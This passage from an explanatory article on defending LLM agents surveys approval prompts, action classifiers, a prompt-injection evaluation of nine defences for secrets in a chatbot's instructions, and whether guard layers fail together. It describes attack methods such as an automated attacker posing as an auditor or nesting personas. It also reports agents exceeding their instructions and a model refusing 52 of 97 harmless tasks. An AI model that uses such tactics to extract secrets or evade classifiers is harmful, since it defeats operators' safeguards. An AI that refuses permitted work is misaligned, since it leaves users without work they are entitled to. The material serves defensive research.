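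Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask the user for approval while the agent works, and 16 let users limit what the agent can reach. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 harmless tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with an average of only 0.75 approval requests per task. However, the approvers were simulated, and real people get careless about approving requests.

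According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the figures to justify asking users less often. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to a few substantial questions than to many small ones.

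Anthropic's replacement for these requests, a classifier that judges the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

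### Checking the answer for a known secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine ways of protecting three secrets in a chatbot's instructions. The attacker was a language model that sent ten prompts per round, kept the five that worked best and rewrote them. It could use more than 40 strategies, including posing as an auditor and asking for help with code. A reply scored 0.3 for each secret it contained, plus smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases copied from its instructions.

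| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Revealed everything by round 9 |
| Input filter (list of patterns plus a model) | Broke in round 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | Broke in round 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | Broke in round 84 |
| Instructions labelled as higher priority | Broke in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | Broke in round 277 |
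| Output check in application code | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All of the above defences | No leaks in 500 rounds |
| All except the output check | 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, with a top score of 0.10 |

"Broke" here means a score of at least 0.9. The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues repeated the two leak-free configurations three times each and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would total 30,000.

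The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the check and the scoring both search for exact text. If the chatbot spelled a secret backwards, the check would let the reply through and the scoring wouldn't count it as a leak. The test also used only single messages. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and recommends its own tools in the paper.

The principle is sound, though, because a story or false claim of authority can't change the result when a program checks an answer against the shop's list of valid codes. The shop could do better still by keeping the codes out of the chatbot's instructions and having the till check them, since a model can't reveal codes it has never received.

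Nobody can make such a list for harmful advice. The same instructions for making a poison can be worded in countless ways, and many of the words also appear in safety leaflets. Checking an answer therefore requires judging its meaning, which makes the check itself a classifier.

### Training the protected model to judge the answer

The protected model can make that judgement itself before it answers. To train it for framed requests, a developer can present one harmful request as a plain question, a story, a job and a poem, and penalise any answer that gives the user dangerous information. The developer also needs harmless requests in the same frames, or the model may learn to refuse stories. The trained model should write the customer's scene in the shop but have the assistant read out an invented code. OpenAI introduced similar training, called "safe completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025.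 It rewards helpful answers that stay within the safety rules, instead of teaching the model only to accept or refuse each request. Differences in training may partly explain why verse worked much better on some developers' models than on others in the poetry study, though that study didn't isolate the effect of training.

Stricter models can also refuse harmless work. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. Some of these refusals presumably happened with CaMeL switched on, since the model completed 69% of the tasks without it. The researchers suggest that Fable 5 associates the benchmark with attacks, which would be the same kind of mistake as an input filter flagging the word "ignore". Anthropic's classifiers may have caused some of the refusals.

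### Reviewing accounts and learning from new attacks

A developer can also respond after an attack has succeeded. A filter too weak to block individual messages reliably may still identify an attacker's account. Suppose it flags 20% of an attacker's messages and 1% of everyone else's, and one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker. Only about 2% of the flagged messages would come from attackers. If the developer instead reviews accounts with at least four flags in 50 messages, then, assuming flags are independent, the review would include 99.4% of attackers and 0.16% of other users. About 38% of the reviewed accounts would belong to attackers.

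Counts of how often each user triggers the filter are good enough for a human reviewer but not for automatic bans, because a novelist or security worker who triggers it as often as an attacker would have the same count.

New attacks can also become training material. Anthropic had the safety organisation Apollo Research attack the classifier that judges Claude Code's actions, then gave the classifier more information about the files and systems it was protecting. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were dangerous actions by an agent, so the result is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

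*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) describes a defence that works without retraining. When a jailbreak succeeds, the system writes a rule that describes the disguise, such as a persona nested inside another persona, but not the harmful topic. It applies up to two relevant rules to each later prompt, so it can refuse the same disguise when someone uses it for a different request. Hu and Hooi report substantially fewer successful attacks and no increase in refusals of harmless prompts as the rules accumulate. But the system learns only from harmful answers that it detects, and the same model writes and judges the answers.

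### What an input filter adds

An input filter has a smaller job in such a system. It still removes crude and widely shared attacks cheaply.

A classifier can also warn without blocking. In Claude Code, a probe scans web pages, files and other material that the agent retrieves. If something resembles an injection, the system adds a warning and reminds the agent what the user asked for. A false warning does much less harm than a mistaken block, so the operator can set a lower threshold. The operator can also use the flags in the account reviews.

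Finally, a filter makes an attack take longer. In tests by Deep and colleagues, the undefended chatbot revealed everything after about 90 prompts, and the one with an input filter did so after about 390. An automated attacker can easily send 390 prompts, but they leave a record that an operator can act on.

### Whether the layers fail together

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct formula is

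P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the second layer misses every attack that the first misses, the combined miss rate is still 10%. Layers that share training data or a base model may well miss the same attacks. Wang and colleagues object similarly to using one language model to guard another, because an injection that manipulates the agent could also manipulate its judge.

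Guard models tend to fail on the same prompts. In Young's test, at least seven of the ten models failed on 291 of the 1,445 prompts, or 20%. If ten models each failed half the time, independently of one another, at least seven would fail on only 17% of prompts, and three of the tested models failed less than a fifth of the time. Shared training data could explain the overlap, but so could prompts that are hard for any model or have debatable labels.

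Other results show that combined defences can stop attacks that get past them individually. Deep and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro both as the chatbot and in the input filter. Each defence that leaked on its own eventually reached a leakage score of at least 0.9, but the same defences combined never scored above 0.10 in 5,000 attacks. In a prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to its tools. An automatic review of its actions reduced this to 5.83%, stopping about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The newest Claude models let through only 0.09% without it, too few to measure what the review added.

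Giving the layers different information may matter as much as giving them different training. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made different mistakes. Claude Code's action classifier is a Claude model, but it reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It never receives the web page that deceived the agent or the agent's explanation of why an action is safe. Anthropic argues that an attacker would find it much harder to get past both this classifier and the probe that scans incoming text, but its account of the design doesn't include a measurement of how often the two miss the same attack.
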